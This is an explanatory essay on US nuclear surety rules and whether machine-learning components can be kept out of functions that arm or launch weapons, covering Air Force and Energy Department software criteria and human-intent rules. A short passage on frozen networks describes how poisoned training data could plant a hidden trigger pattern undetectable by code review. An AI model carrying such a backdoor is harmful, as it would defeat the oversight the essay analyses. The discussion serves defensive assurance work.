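# Keeping machine-learning components outside surety-critical nuclear functions

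## Nuclear surety, command and control, and where machine learning enters

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, intended to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use. *Nuclear Surety*, a 2020 Department of Defense handbook chapter, describes the aim as a weapon that always detonates on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The two parts of this aim conflict, because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also malfunction and block an authorised one.

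Nuclear surety developed around hardware and people, such as switches, locks, guards and officers working in pairs. Machine learning is software whose behaviour engineers fit to example data instead of writing it out as rules. It has instead entered through the sensors and analysis that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. These are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide and direct nuclear forces. Most of the public rules are American, so what outsiders know about surety or NC3 is mainly US practice.

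### The four surety standards

US surety rests on four standards. The current text is in Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which took effect that December. In paraphrase, the standards call for measures to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident or incident, or after an aircraft has jettisoned it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
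3. prevent those same four steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones, such as a fire or a crash;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of the four steps without authority.

Pre-arming configures a weapon so that a later step will start the sequence towards detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. Launching applies to missiles, and releasing applies to bombs and missiles that leave an aircraft.

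The digital wording is the notable change. In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior acquisition official, said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. "Digital means" now covers any logical access to a weapon system's computers, control equipment or interfaces through hardware, firmware or software. The instruction does not mention artificial intelligence. But a military department must certify software, among other things, before nuclear operations, and that duty would presumably cover a learned component inside a weapon system like any other program. Changes to the standards, including the new wording, take effect only after the department issues implementing rules and the services revise their own.

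"Prevent" has a weaker meaning in these standards than in ordinary speech. The Department of Defense defines it as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance". Warheads must be designed so that in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation does not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. A surety claim is therefore a claim about how small a probability is, and whoever makes it needs a way to determine that probability.

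### The five functions of nuclear command

The standards concern weapons and the systems that deliver them. The decision to use them takes shape elsewhere, in the five functions of nuclear command, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, takes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a US government statement of nuclear policy. Their common short names are situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. (The Review's own labels are longer and divide the last two a little differently.)

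Situation monitoring means detecting a launch and working out what it is. Planning means preparing the options, both standing war plans and "adaptive" ones tailored to a crisis. In decision-making, the President confers with his advisers. Force direction means sending the resulting order to the forces and making sure they carry it out. Force management means keeping missiles, aircraft, submarines and crews fit for use from day to day.

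Planning and force management go on all the time, long before any warning, and machine learning is easy to add to both. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list among the established uses predictive maintenance, in which an algorithm finds patterns in past equipment failures and flags the next one. In August 2026 the Air Force was also looking for a single AI interface to maintenance records spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. For planning, Hays describes proposed tools that would model escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time.

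### From sensor to weapon

The other three functions link up into a chain. Suppose that a ballistic missile lifts off somewhere in Eurasia.

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would probably detect a missile's hot exhaust first, and ground radars, such as the one at Clear in Alaska, would pick up the missile later. The United States wants confirmation from two types of sensor that rely on different physics, because whatever fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well. This is called dual phenomenology. By the 1970s, American warning satellites were already matching infrared signatures without human help. The programs that identify a launch and its trajectory are rule-based, according to Mishra and Reiner, and pass their results to human operators for validation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman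 was developing a machine-learning program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Other proposals would use machine learning to compare a suspect signature with those of past launches, or to find unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

The data then go to a warning centre. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data, while Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, is still responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Machine learning comes closest to routine use at this stage. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a tool that merges data from more than 300 military,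 commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

The Pentagon wants to go further. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, invited bids for software to fuse radar, imagery and classified intelligence on space and missile threats and show the result within five seconds. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is not described as an NC3 system. However, it would provide both displays for operators and a direct feed to other machines, which would drive "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows" rather than advise a person. Hays sees a related gap in the sensors. The infrared satellites are formally certified for nuclear use, but newer, more dispersed satellite networks are not, and it is unclear how officers should weigh the poorer data or the AI tools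 that combine data from both.

If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of conferences by secure link. The first assesses the data, a missile attack conference then brings in the President, the Secretary of Defense and the senior commanders, and the last oversees the sending of orders. The early stages filter out errors. In 1979, for example, a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD, and the alarm stopped at the threat assessment conference. But the whole process has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and much less for a missile from a nearby submarine. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make the warning clearer and so leave more time to confer. He also cites experts who fear that automated decision aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation.

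The President alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. He proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps close by and picks from the options in a briefcase that a military aide carries. Scharre and Depp (2026) note in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that official policy bars machines from making this choice, and that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control. The same policy supports using machines as advisers, and Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

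Once the President has chosen, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon turns his choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short, encrypted and authenticated order. It goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action in carrying out an order. This stops short of a ban because it allows any use that officials judge harmless to the safeguards. There is more activity in the systems that support the message. Scharre and Depp mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, and Hays describes programs that could detect jamming and reroute traffic faster than operators can.

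The crew who receive the message check it against sealed authenticators they already hold. Two people must act, and neither knows enough to finish the procedure alone. Most US weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. "Stronglinks" deeper inside the weapon are switches that close off the firing system until each receives its own pattern of long and short pulses. One of these patterns stands for human intent. Designers may not store it in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. In a fire or crash, a nearby "weaklink" fails before the stronglinks do and leaves the weapon inoperable.

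Hays raises the possibility that even at this last link, AI might strengthen authentication or spot anomalies in a weapon's status. He weighs this against the danger that someone could corrupt software so close to the arming mechanism or feed it false data. AI's main selling point is speed, which fits poorly with locks that engineers built partly to slow people down.

It is hard to judge from outside how much machine learning is used along the whole chain, partly because the directives on certifying NC3 systems are classified. Mishra and Reiner describe narrow tools in supporting roles and believe that integration is speeding up, since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not directly mention AI and by 2025 Strategic Command was asking for data scientists. Scharre and Depp, writing in June 2026, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in intelligence analysis,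 conventional planning and office work. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the first rests largely on official statements of intent and the second on where the Pentagon is putting its effort. The intent has not faded, since Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside modernising NC3.

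### What sets a learned component apart

A conventional warning program follows rules written by people. For example, a rule might raise an alert if an infrared source is brighter than a set threshold and moves in a way only a rocket could. An engineer can read the rule, argue about the threshold and work out how the rule handles borderline cases.

With machine learning, developers instead collect examples labelled, for instance, "missile" or "not missile". They then run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Large language models have billions or trillions of parameters. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the parameters afterwards.

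Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have preferred deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. A trained network with frozen parameters can also be deterministic, but planners who use one lose the other quality that Mishra and Reiner mention, reasoning that a person can inspect and verify beforehand.

Ordinary software also fails, and technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But an engineer who finds a programming error in the code can state which inputs trigger it and repair it. A learned classifier may be right 99.9 per cent of the time in testing yet make errors that follow no pattern the tester can describe, and retraining it to remove some of them may create others.

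Unfamiliar inputs make this worse. The fit holds for cases that resemble the training examples, but the program still produces an answer for other cases, sometimes with a high confidence score. Narrow systems often need retraining when their surroundings change, and military training data are scarce. Data on large nuclear attacks are especially scarce because none has ever happened, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations. An attacker also has good reason to make a real attack look different from the training examples, or to poison the training data in advance.

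Testing cannot easily show that a machine-learning component meets nuclear safety requirements. If a component passes *n* independent trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the limit for a warhead in an accident, a developer would need about three million trials without failure, all representative of real use. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion. Warhead designers instead argue from physics that lightning does not imitate a stronglink's pulse pattern and that the weaklink fails first, but nobody has a comparable argument for a large neural network.

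### The separation proposal

The separation proposal would keep machine learning out of functions that must meet a surety standard, namely those that authorise, arm and launch nuclear weapons. It could still advise the people in nuclear command, for instance by sorting sensor tracks or summarising intelligence. Officials first designate the critical functions and the critical signals that help to activate them. Under US Air Force rules, critical functions are those that ready a weapon for use. Engineers then isolate these functions, physically or logically, so that no learned component can alter their state, and only an authorised person can engage them. The proposal is attractive because a learned component's errors would have no path to arm the weapon, even if the problems described above remain unsolved.

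A machine-learning component could still influence a launch through the person who decides. A President with fifteen minutes to decide and a confident assessment to go on may order a launch, and every lock downstream would work correctly and allow it. Agahi raises this concern about warning systems. AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat, and its assessments could still sway leaders. As worded, the four surety standards do not cover a launch ordered by a misinformed President, because it is not an accident, it is deliberate, and competent authority has directed it. The Department of Defense calls the safety, security and control of nuclear command paramount, but leaves that subject to a separate, classified directive. The proposal therefore faces the question of how far a component can influence the use of nuclear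 weapons when it can affect only the person who decides.

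## How US rules decide which functions are critical

The separation proposal depends on distinguishing functions where machine learning is allowed from those where it is not. The US Air Force already makes a similar distinction for ordinary software in its manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, last amended August 2022). The manual does not mention artificial intelligence, so its effect on a learned component has to be inferred from its general rules.

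### What the manual covers

The manual applies to nuclear weapon system software that receives, stores, processes or transmits data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon, or to authorise or monitor its use. It also covers programmable chips that do the same work, test software for weapons and their connections, some control software for the buildings that house weapons, and any other program that exchanges data with software in these groups.

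"Software" also has a broad meaning here, covering scripts, configuration files, "external parameters" and data files that affect how a weapon system acts. A trained neural network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its parameters, which developers often store in a separate data file, so a developer could not certify only the short program that runs the network and dismiss the parameters as data.

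Within this wide field, the strictest rules concern critical signals. A critical signal is an action or a transfer of information that intentionally helps to activate a critical function in the proper way, or to disable one for safety. Its path runs from human intent, meaning an authorised person's action to engage the function, to the point where the function activates. There are seven types:

- **Authorise:** entry of the code for a permissive action link or a similar lock.
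- **Prearm:** activation of the initial, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission.
- **Launch:** activation of the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon.
- **Release:** separation of a weapon from an aircraft.
- **Arm:** readying a weapon for its fuzing signal.
- **Navigation validation:** confirmation of the target's location before fuzing, together with protection of the targeting data.
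- **Safing command:** a message that puts the weapon in a state where the final irreversible step cannot cause a nuclear detonation.

Unlike the other commands, the safing command creates a safety failure if it gets lost, because the weapon may stay ready for use after its crew has withdrawn consent. A lost launch signal makes the weapon less reliable, but the Air Force does not count that as a safety failure because nothing has activated.

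Targeting data counts as critical because of navigation validation, although mission planning software for aircraft is exempt. A weapon system may combine two independent navigation sources that rely on different physics, such as inertial navigation and radar, and neither source then needs its own independent verification. But the program that merges them would most likely need the most demanding kind of independent verification, because an error there affects the combined result.

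A companion manual on weapon system design from the Department of the Air Force (2023), DAFMAN 91-118, sets probability limits for most of these functions. In normal conditions, the chance that faults send the prearm signals inadvertently must be below one in a million per aircraft or other delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. For an inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile, the limit is one in a trillion per missile. The design must also ensure that no single component's failure can authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. So even if officials allowed a learned component into one of these functions, it could not be the only safeguard against a fault.

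Neither manual lists early warning or advice to leaders among its critical functions or signals. The path starts with an authorised person's action, and whatever led that person to act comes before it.

### The impact test

A critical signal may pass through many processors, cables and programs on its way to the weapon. Most of them cannot do anything meaningful to it, and certifying all of them to the highest level would be expensive. Paragraph 3.2 of the software manual therefore limits "impact" to components that meet at least one of two conditions:

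- **Meaning:** the component has the designed ability to interpret the critical signal.
- **Alteration:** the component can change the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or stop the system from returning to a safe state. This condition does not apply if the receiver can verify the signal's integrity and validity, and the receiver should also be able to verify its source.

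Software with an impact on a critical signal is "nuclear critical software". So is software that can block a safing command.

The manual's example is a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. Suppose a control unit encrypts the signal and adds an authentication tag, a short number computed from the message and a secret key. The converter has no key, so it only reformats data that looks random and cannot distinguish a prearm command from a routine status report. If a fault in the converter flips a bit, the receiver recomputes the tag, finds a mismatch and discards the message. With a 64-bit tag (the manual does not prescribe a length), a random change would get through about once in 18 quintillion attempts. The converter therefore has no safety impact on the signal, and under this test, it doesn't matter whether it contains a lookup table or a neural network.

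Encryption alone would not always be enough, because some ciphers hide a message but let anyone who handles it flip chosen bits without reading them. The receiver would then decrypt an altered command, so it is important that the receiver can check the signal.

The converter's exemption depends on the cryptography around it. If someone broke the cipher or stole the key, the converter would become critical even though its code had not changed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms, and their statement does not concern nuclear systems. The Air Force treats the technology that encrypts and decrypts critical signals as part of those signals' path, so that technology is not exempt.

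The words "designed ability" also pose a difficulty. An engineer who writes a conventional program knows which messages it can interpret, but a trained network may learn distinctions that nobody intended. For example, a learned converter handling unprotected signals might treat prearm commands differently from other traffic. The meaning condition, read literally, would not cover this, because nobody designed the ability. The alteration condition probably would, and it is the safer one to rely on for learned components.

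### Three learned components

Jamming can corrupt a launch message sent by radio, and a model trained on past messages could repair it by guessing the missing parts. To do this, the model must interpret what is left, so it meets the meaning condition. It also alters the signal. A check by the receiver would not exempt the model, because such a check lifts only the alteration condition.

A separate rule bars software from repairing prearm signals or authorisation codes, except through "mathematically deterministic" error correction such as a Reed-Solomon code. The sender adds check symbols calculated from the message. With 2*t* check symbols, the receiver can recover the original exactly as long as no more than *t* symbols are wrong. This calculation does not depend on which message is more likely, whereas a learned model will lean towards a particular ending if most of its training messages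 ended that way.

Being deterministic seems a weak reason to allow a frozen model under the exception, which is for error-correcting operations. The Air Force's examples are standard algorithms with known limits on what they can correct. The rule covers prearm signals and authorisation codes but not the rest of a launch message, which would still have to go through the impact test.

Learned repair would also weaken a protection built into the signals. The Air Force requires valid commands to have bit patterns different enough that two flipped bits cannot turn one into another. A command with one or two flipped bits is therefore invalid, and the weapon system should not act on it. A model trained to repair signals would instead move it towards the most plausible valid command.

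TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI can help orders reach their destination quickly and securely. A model that routes encrypted traffic at first seems similar to the converter, because it reads an address and forwards contents that it cannot interpret and cannot alter without detection.

But a router also controls whether and when a message arrives, so its classification depends on the traffic it carries. A router that can drop a safing command is nuclear critical software, however good the encryption, while dropping a launch order is a failure of reliability.

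Software that undergoes independent verification must send safing commands ahead of all other messages, but a router cannot identify those commands if they are encrypted. Engineers could add an unencrypted label, although the router could then interpret part of the signal. Sending safing commands by a separate route without the learned component looks simpler.

A router that carries only launch or prearm signals may still need independent verification if a developer built its software specifically for the weapon system. The manual covers weapon systems, not NC3 as a whole, so it is unclear how far its rules apply to the long-distance networks that carry presidential orders.

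**A model that predicts component failures** is the easiest case if it works only on maintenance records. It does not handle critical signals, so it meets neither condition, and a mechanic reads its output.

The answer can change if the model starts to replace tests. The manual calls for independent verification of software that checks a critical component before installation. It calls for the same verification of software that looks for damage in the parts that make a weapon safe, if that software could pass a damaged part. A model that predicts two more years of life for a worn switch could make the same error. There is good reason to treat the model as test software if technicians skip a test because it predicts that the part is sound, although the manual does not address this situation. There is little reason to do so if they use its predictions only to add inspections.

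DAFMAN 91-118 suggests a practical way to keep a machine-learning failure predictor outside the critical functions. It exempts depot-level test equipment from certification when units verify the critical circuits again before using the parts with nuclear weapons. A failure predictor could be treated the same way if a conventional test always followed it. This reasoning would not apply if the predictor were connected to the weapon so that a forecast fault triggered a safing command, because the model would then initiate a critical signal.

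### The software rules and a frozen network

Nuclear critical software must pass a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. A separate organisation checks that the software does what the safety requirements demand, that it does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, and that nobody has sabotaged it. Components such as those that carry targeting data within an aircraft or missile go through a lighter procedure, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, which leaves out the search for sabotage and unintended actions. In both cases, the reviewers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, and they may not join the development team for at least three years after leaving the review.

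Air Force rules would exclude much of current machine learning before it reached the reviewers. They allow new software only in Ada, C or C++, which excludes Python, the usual language of machine learning. They ban just-in-time compilation, where the computer translates a program into machine code while running it, because the result can vary from one run to the next. Components that affect critical signals may not include general-purpose computers. Commercial software is acceptable only if its source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. A large language model running on a company's servers would break several of these rules.

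A small frozen network written in C is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a classifier with 50,000 parameters, stops the training and copies the parameters into a C file as a table of constants. A few loops multiply and add them. The program has a fixed memory layout and runs on a single-core processor.

This network complies with the ban on self-modifying code because it cannot change its own instructions or parameters. A network that kept learning in service would not be acceptable, even if parameters do not count as instructions, because the Air Force may field only the certified configuration. A bit-for-bit comparison would reveal the changed parameters.

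Reproducible execution is not a major obstacle either, because the same input leads to the same operations in the same order, without random choices or new memory allocation. Reviewers can also recompile the source code and confirm that the result matches the program they received.

Some of the other checks are easy to pass but give reviewers little information. For example, the Air Force prefers to find unused code by statement coverage, in which testers run the program until they have exercised every line. A conventional program needs many tests for this, because different branches handle different situations. The network has hardly any branches, so a single input runs nearly every line. Reviewers therefore learn almost nothing from complete coverage about how the network will handle other inputs.

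Auditing the source code presents a more serious difficulty. The manual states that all source code, even when another program has generated it, "should be intelligible and easily audited". The loops meet this standard, but the table does not, because an auditor can read all 50,000 numbers without learning what the network will do in an unusual case. The word "should" gives the certifying officials more discretion than the "shall" in the ban on self-modifying code, but it is hard to see how they could call the table intelligible.

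Traceability raises a similar problem. Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the lowest unit of the software, usually a function or procedure. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the lines that stop an arm signal when a precondition is missing. The network uses the same multiplication loop for every requirement, and the behaviour that satisfies any one of them is spread across its parameters.

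Reviewers could carry out an independent cross-check, but they would have trouble showing, as the rules require, that the system performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". If the classifier takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, there are 256^1024, or about 10^2466, possible inputs, so reviewers can test only a tiny sample. A saboteur who tampered with the training data could make the network behave normally except when a particular pattern appears, and neither the loops nor the table would necessarily look suspicious.

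Rebuilding the program from its source would not help, because the saboteur did the damage before the C file existed. To check the training stage, reviewers would need the training data and a way to repeat the training. The manual has no rules specifically for training data, but developers must acquire compilers in ways that prevent anyone from planting malicious code, such as "blind buys" in which the supplier does not know what the tool is for. A future rule could require similar care with training data, since the data shape the finished program at least as much as a compiler does.

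DAFMAN 91-118 also requires every certified item that interfaces with a critical function to demonstrate compliance with the probability limits. If the network alone had to meet the one-in-a-trillion limit for an inadvertent launch, the 3/*n* rule would require about three trillion simulated missile lifetimes without failure. Designers can meet the limit by combining independent safeguards, so the network would not have to meet it alone, but they would still need a defensible figure for the network's contribution.

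These rules make a learned component on a critical path very hard to justify, although they do not use the word "AI". They do not ban such components, because a programme office that cannot comply with a requirement can apply for a deviation.

The rules also leave room for such a component elsewhere. A 2022 attachment prohibits developers from using continuous delivery, the frequent release of software updates through an automated process, for nuclear critical software. They may use it for other software in the weapon system if the critical software takes no input from that software and sends status information out over a one-way link. A model that needs regular retraining would fit this arrangement well. It could receive the weapon's status and advise a person, but it would have no data path back to the critical software. This is very close to the separation proposal, although the Air Force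 arrived at it because of how often software changes.

### The Energy Department's order

The Department of Energy is responsible for designing and building US warheads, and it has its own surety rules. The department approved the current version, Order 452.1G, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, on 5 August 2026. The order does not mention AI either.

The order starts from possible accidents and contains neither a list of critical signals nor an impact test. For every credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive, it requires a "positive measure" that interrupts the sequence and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Four further standards cover unauthorised access and theft, malevolent acts that could lead to unauthorised use, and the design features of new and refurbished weapons.

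The order's numerical limits for a premature detonation match the Defense Department's. They apply until the weapon receives its "enabling input stimuli", the signals, physical environments and other inputs that operate its safety devices. The term is the order's closest equivalent to a critical signal, but it is broader because it covers physical conditions as well as messages.

Under these rules, a developer who wanted to use a learned component for safety would have to show that it could serve as a positive measure. The department prefers to remove the hazard. Failing that, it wants engineered measures, preferably passive rather than active. A network that monitors sensors and intervenes would be an active measure. Using two networks as the two independent measures would also be doubtful, because networks trained on similar data may fail on the same unusual input.

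The Energy Department's rules extend further than the Air Force's. The department's requirements for "digital assurance" cover digital technology both inside a weapon and in the facilities that design, produce and test weapons, so they could apply to a learned tool that inspects parts on a production line. The Air Force does not require certification for compilers and certain other development tools, although it expects them to be mature and to come from a reputable supplier.

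The other difference concerns information. The Energy Department's order is meant to prevent "denial of authorized use", which includes unauthorised acts that create a false perception that a weapon's critical components are not working. If someone tampered with a failure predictor so that it reported faults in sound warhead parts, the Air Force's impact test would not catch it, because the predictor never touches a critical signal. Under the Energy Department's definition, the tampering could still be a surety problem because it could lead people to believe that the parts had failed. An accidental error by the same predictor would not count, because the definition covers only unauthorised acts.

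Some of the detail is not public. A classified attachment specifies how long use-control devices must delay an unauthorised person, and the specific digital requirements are in separate directives.

### The rewrite and rules elsewhere

The Air Force has been rewriting DAFMAN 91-119. The work took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in June 2025, with publication expected later that year, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. Segura says in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, other agencies and industry took part over three days.

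The new edition does not seem to have been published. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 manual with its 2022 amendment. Segura gives emerging technology, cyber requirements and changing Defense Department standards as reasons for the rewrite but does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the new edition will cover it. The Air Force also wants to give weapons programmes more flexibility, and the head of the Weapons Safety Division promised them compliance "without slowing you down". For a learned component, a small change to the rule on intelligible source code could matter more than a new paragraph on AI.

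Because of the delay, the 2020 manual also still repeats an older version of the fourth surety standard, which calls for "adequate security" and does not mention digital means. The Air Force's software rules therefore do not yet include the Defense Department's 2024 wording.

A now-inactive handbook for naval aviation (NPFC, 1993) also required that no single component failure prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Some US criteria also apply abroad. DAFMAN 91-118 requires countries that host US weapons to submit certification documents for certain equipment used with those weapons.

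These rules do not show how Russia, China, Britain, France or the other nuclear-armed states designate their own critical functions. China's 2024 agreement with the United States covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not set a shared test for which software that carries out the decision is critical. Another state could keep the same promise and classify that software differently.

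## Human intent: what the rules ask of the person who acts

Under the US Air Force's software rules, every critical signal has to begin with human intent, meaning an action by an authorised person. The Department of the Air Force warns that software can bypass this intent by generating or passing on a signal that nobody authorised, or fail to carry it out by not sending a safing command.

### Steps towards use and steps away from it

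Under paragraph 8.11 of the manual, designs should make it hard to move a weapon towards use and easy to move it back. Designers should avoid systems that go ahead unless somebody objects, such as one that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch, because an operator who had fainted would count as consenting.

Before the software issues the final irreversible signal, which launches or releases the weapon, it must receive two distinct affirmations that the operator cannot make by accident. Related rules for aircraft displays prevent a second press of the same button from turning "lock" into "unlock". The software must also overwrite the unique prearm pattern after sending it, presumably so that a later fault cannot replay an old consent.

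The final signal can be automatic if people have already shown their intent earlier in the sequence. For example, a bomber crew could prearm a weapon and enter its authorisation code, and a computer could then release the weapon at the right point in the flight. The code does not count as one of the two acts if the crew entered it before the mission began. After both acts, the release goes ahead unless someone withdraws consent. This is much like the opt-out design that the Air Force discourages, except that the crew opted in first. A learned program that chose the moment of release could satisfy these intent rules, but it would still be subject to the rules on source code and verification.

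Withdrawing consent takes only one action. The software must then cancel the earlier signals and return the system to its previous state, which is possible until launch or release. Software may also act for safety when nobody has touched a control. The Air Force treats an unrecoverable failure as implied withdrawal and regards every safing command as having "implicit" human intent, but software may not act on an inferred intent to arm a weapon.

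### The two-person concept

The two affirmations can come from the same operator, so they protect against accidental action but not against a person who means harm. To guard against deliberate harm, the U.S. Air Force relies on the two-person concept, which is meant to stop anyone acting alone from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a certified critical component. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

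Both members of a team need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which governs who may do nuclear work. They must have completed surety training, know the task's surety requirements and be able to recognise a wrong step promptly. If either sees one, they must act immediately to stop it. A lone person in the zone who has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon creates a reportable violation, even if they touch nothing. Units may depart from the concept if a weapon system's own safety rules allow it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

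These requirements rule out a machine-learning component as the second member of the team, because only people can hold the certification. They do not stop both people from relying on the same component. The second person's job is to notice departures from procedure, but a crew can follow the procedure perfectly while acting on false beliefs about the situation.

How much a second check reduces error depends on whether the two checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of two officers would fail to recognize a false warning one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail about one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same machine-written summary and would overlook the same errors, both will fail one time in ten.

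### Intent as action and informed judgement

The Air Force defines intent by a person's actions rather than their beliefs. An action counts as intent even if the person acted on a false belief, simply adopted a belief from a machine, or did not understand the information they had. A richer standard of informed judgement would consider these things and whether the person was free to refuse.

Aircraft mission planning software is exempt from certification because, according to the Department of the Air Force, the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data" into the weapon system. By this reasoning, entering the coordinates establishes intent regardless of where they came from.

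Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers which nuclear safeguards could carry over to military AI in general and draws a related distinction between integrity and soundness of command. Integrity means that forces act only on genuine orders. Soundness means that there is a check on the orders themselves, either because more than one party must commit the force or because subordinates may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. The human-intent rules mostly serve integrity. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity, which protects their control, but often resist soundness because it constrains them. Soundness does not guarantee informed judgement, since two officials who trust the same faulty assessment could both consent.

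Four situations illustrate where the two standards give different results. In each, an operator makes both affirmations, and the software would accept them.

**The operator is coerced.** An intruder threatens the operator's family, and the operator complies. The action is deliberate, and the operator may fully understand the situation. But the operator is not free to refuse, so the action does not reflect the operator's own judgement. The launch would also breach the second surety standard, because nobody has authorised it. Software can check only codes and preconditions, so protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a second person or codes that the operator does not hold.

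**Forged data deceive the operator.** If the forgery is a launch order, the launch lacks competent authority. The Air Force tries to prevent this by requiring receivers to authenticate whoever sends a critical signal over the air. Authentication helps less when the order is genuine but is based on a forged warning, or when someone changed the target coordinates before the operator typed them in. The operator's action still satisfies the intent rule, although the operator is misinformed about what the action will do or why it is necessary.

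**The operator approves a machine's recommendation without reading it.** The ban on affirmations that an operator could make "inadvertently" does not cover this case, because the operator meant to press the button. The approval fails the richer standard even if the recommendation is correct, since the operator would have approved a wrong one just as readily. This case is especially relevant to advisory AI because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

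An operator who checks the recommendation and agrees with it satisfies both standards, as long as the check could have led the operator to disagree. Comparing a machine's missile alert with separate radar data is such a check. Reading the machine's own explanation of its alert is a much weaker check, because a false alarm can also come with a plausible explanation.

Even a careful operator can be wrong, so nobody could be sure, when acting, that they met a standard requiring true beliefs. Requiring well-founded beliefs is more practical. But an operator deceived by an excellent forgery might also meet that standard, which suggests that no standard for the operator can replace safeguards on the data.

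### Should the definition stay narrow?

One argument for the narrow definition is that engineers can test it. For each mandatory intent requirement, the Air Force's software manual states what reviewers should prove, such as that the software waits for two distinct affirmations before it issues the final irreversible signal. There is no comparable test of whether an operator understood a briefing. A designer who wanted the weapon system to enforce understanding would need a component that assessed the operator's state of mind, perhaps from answers to questions. This component could block an authorised order and might well need machine learning, so an attempt to guarantee human judgement could put a learned component on the critical path.

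The other argument is that judgement belongs to command and doctrine. A launch crew's job is to establish that an order is genuine, not to decide whether nuclear war is justified. If crews had to agree with every order first, some authorised orders would not be carried out. Deliberation is supposed to happen before the order is given. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the United States requires the Secretary of Defense to approve nuclear plans, expects those plans to comply with international law and gives senior officials an advisory role. In India, an executive council provides inputs, and only a political council can authorise use.

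This division of labour fails if nobody along the chain judges the case for launching. A crew trusts the order, the President trusts his advisers, and the advisers trust a display that a machine-learning program has assembled. Each may have good reason for that trust, but the result could still be a launch based on an assessment nobody examined, even though a person took a valid action at every point where the rules require one.

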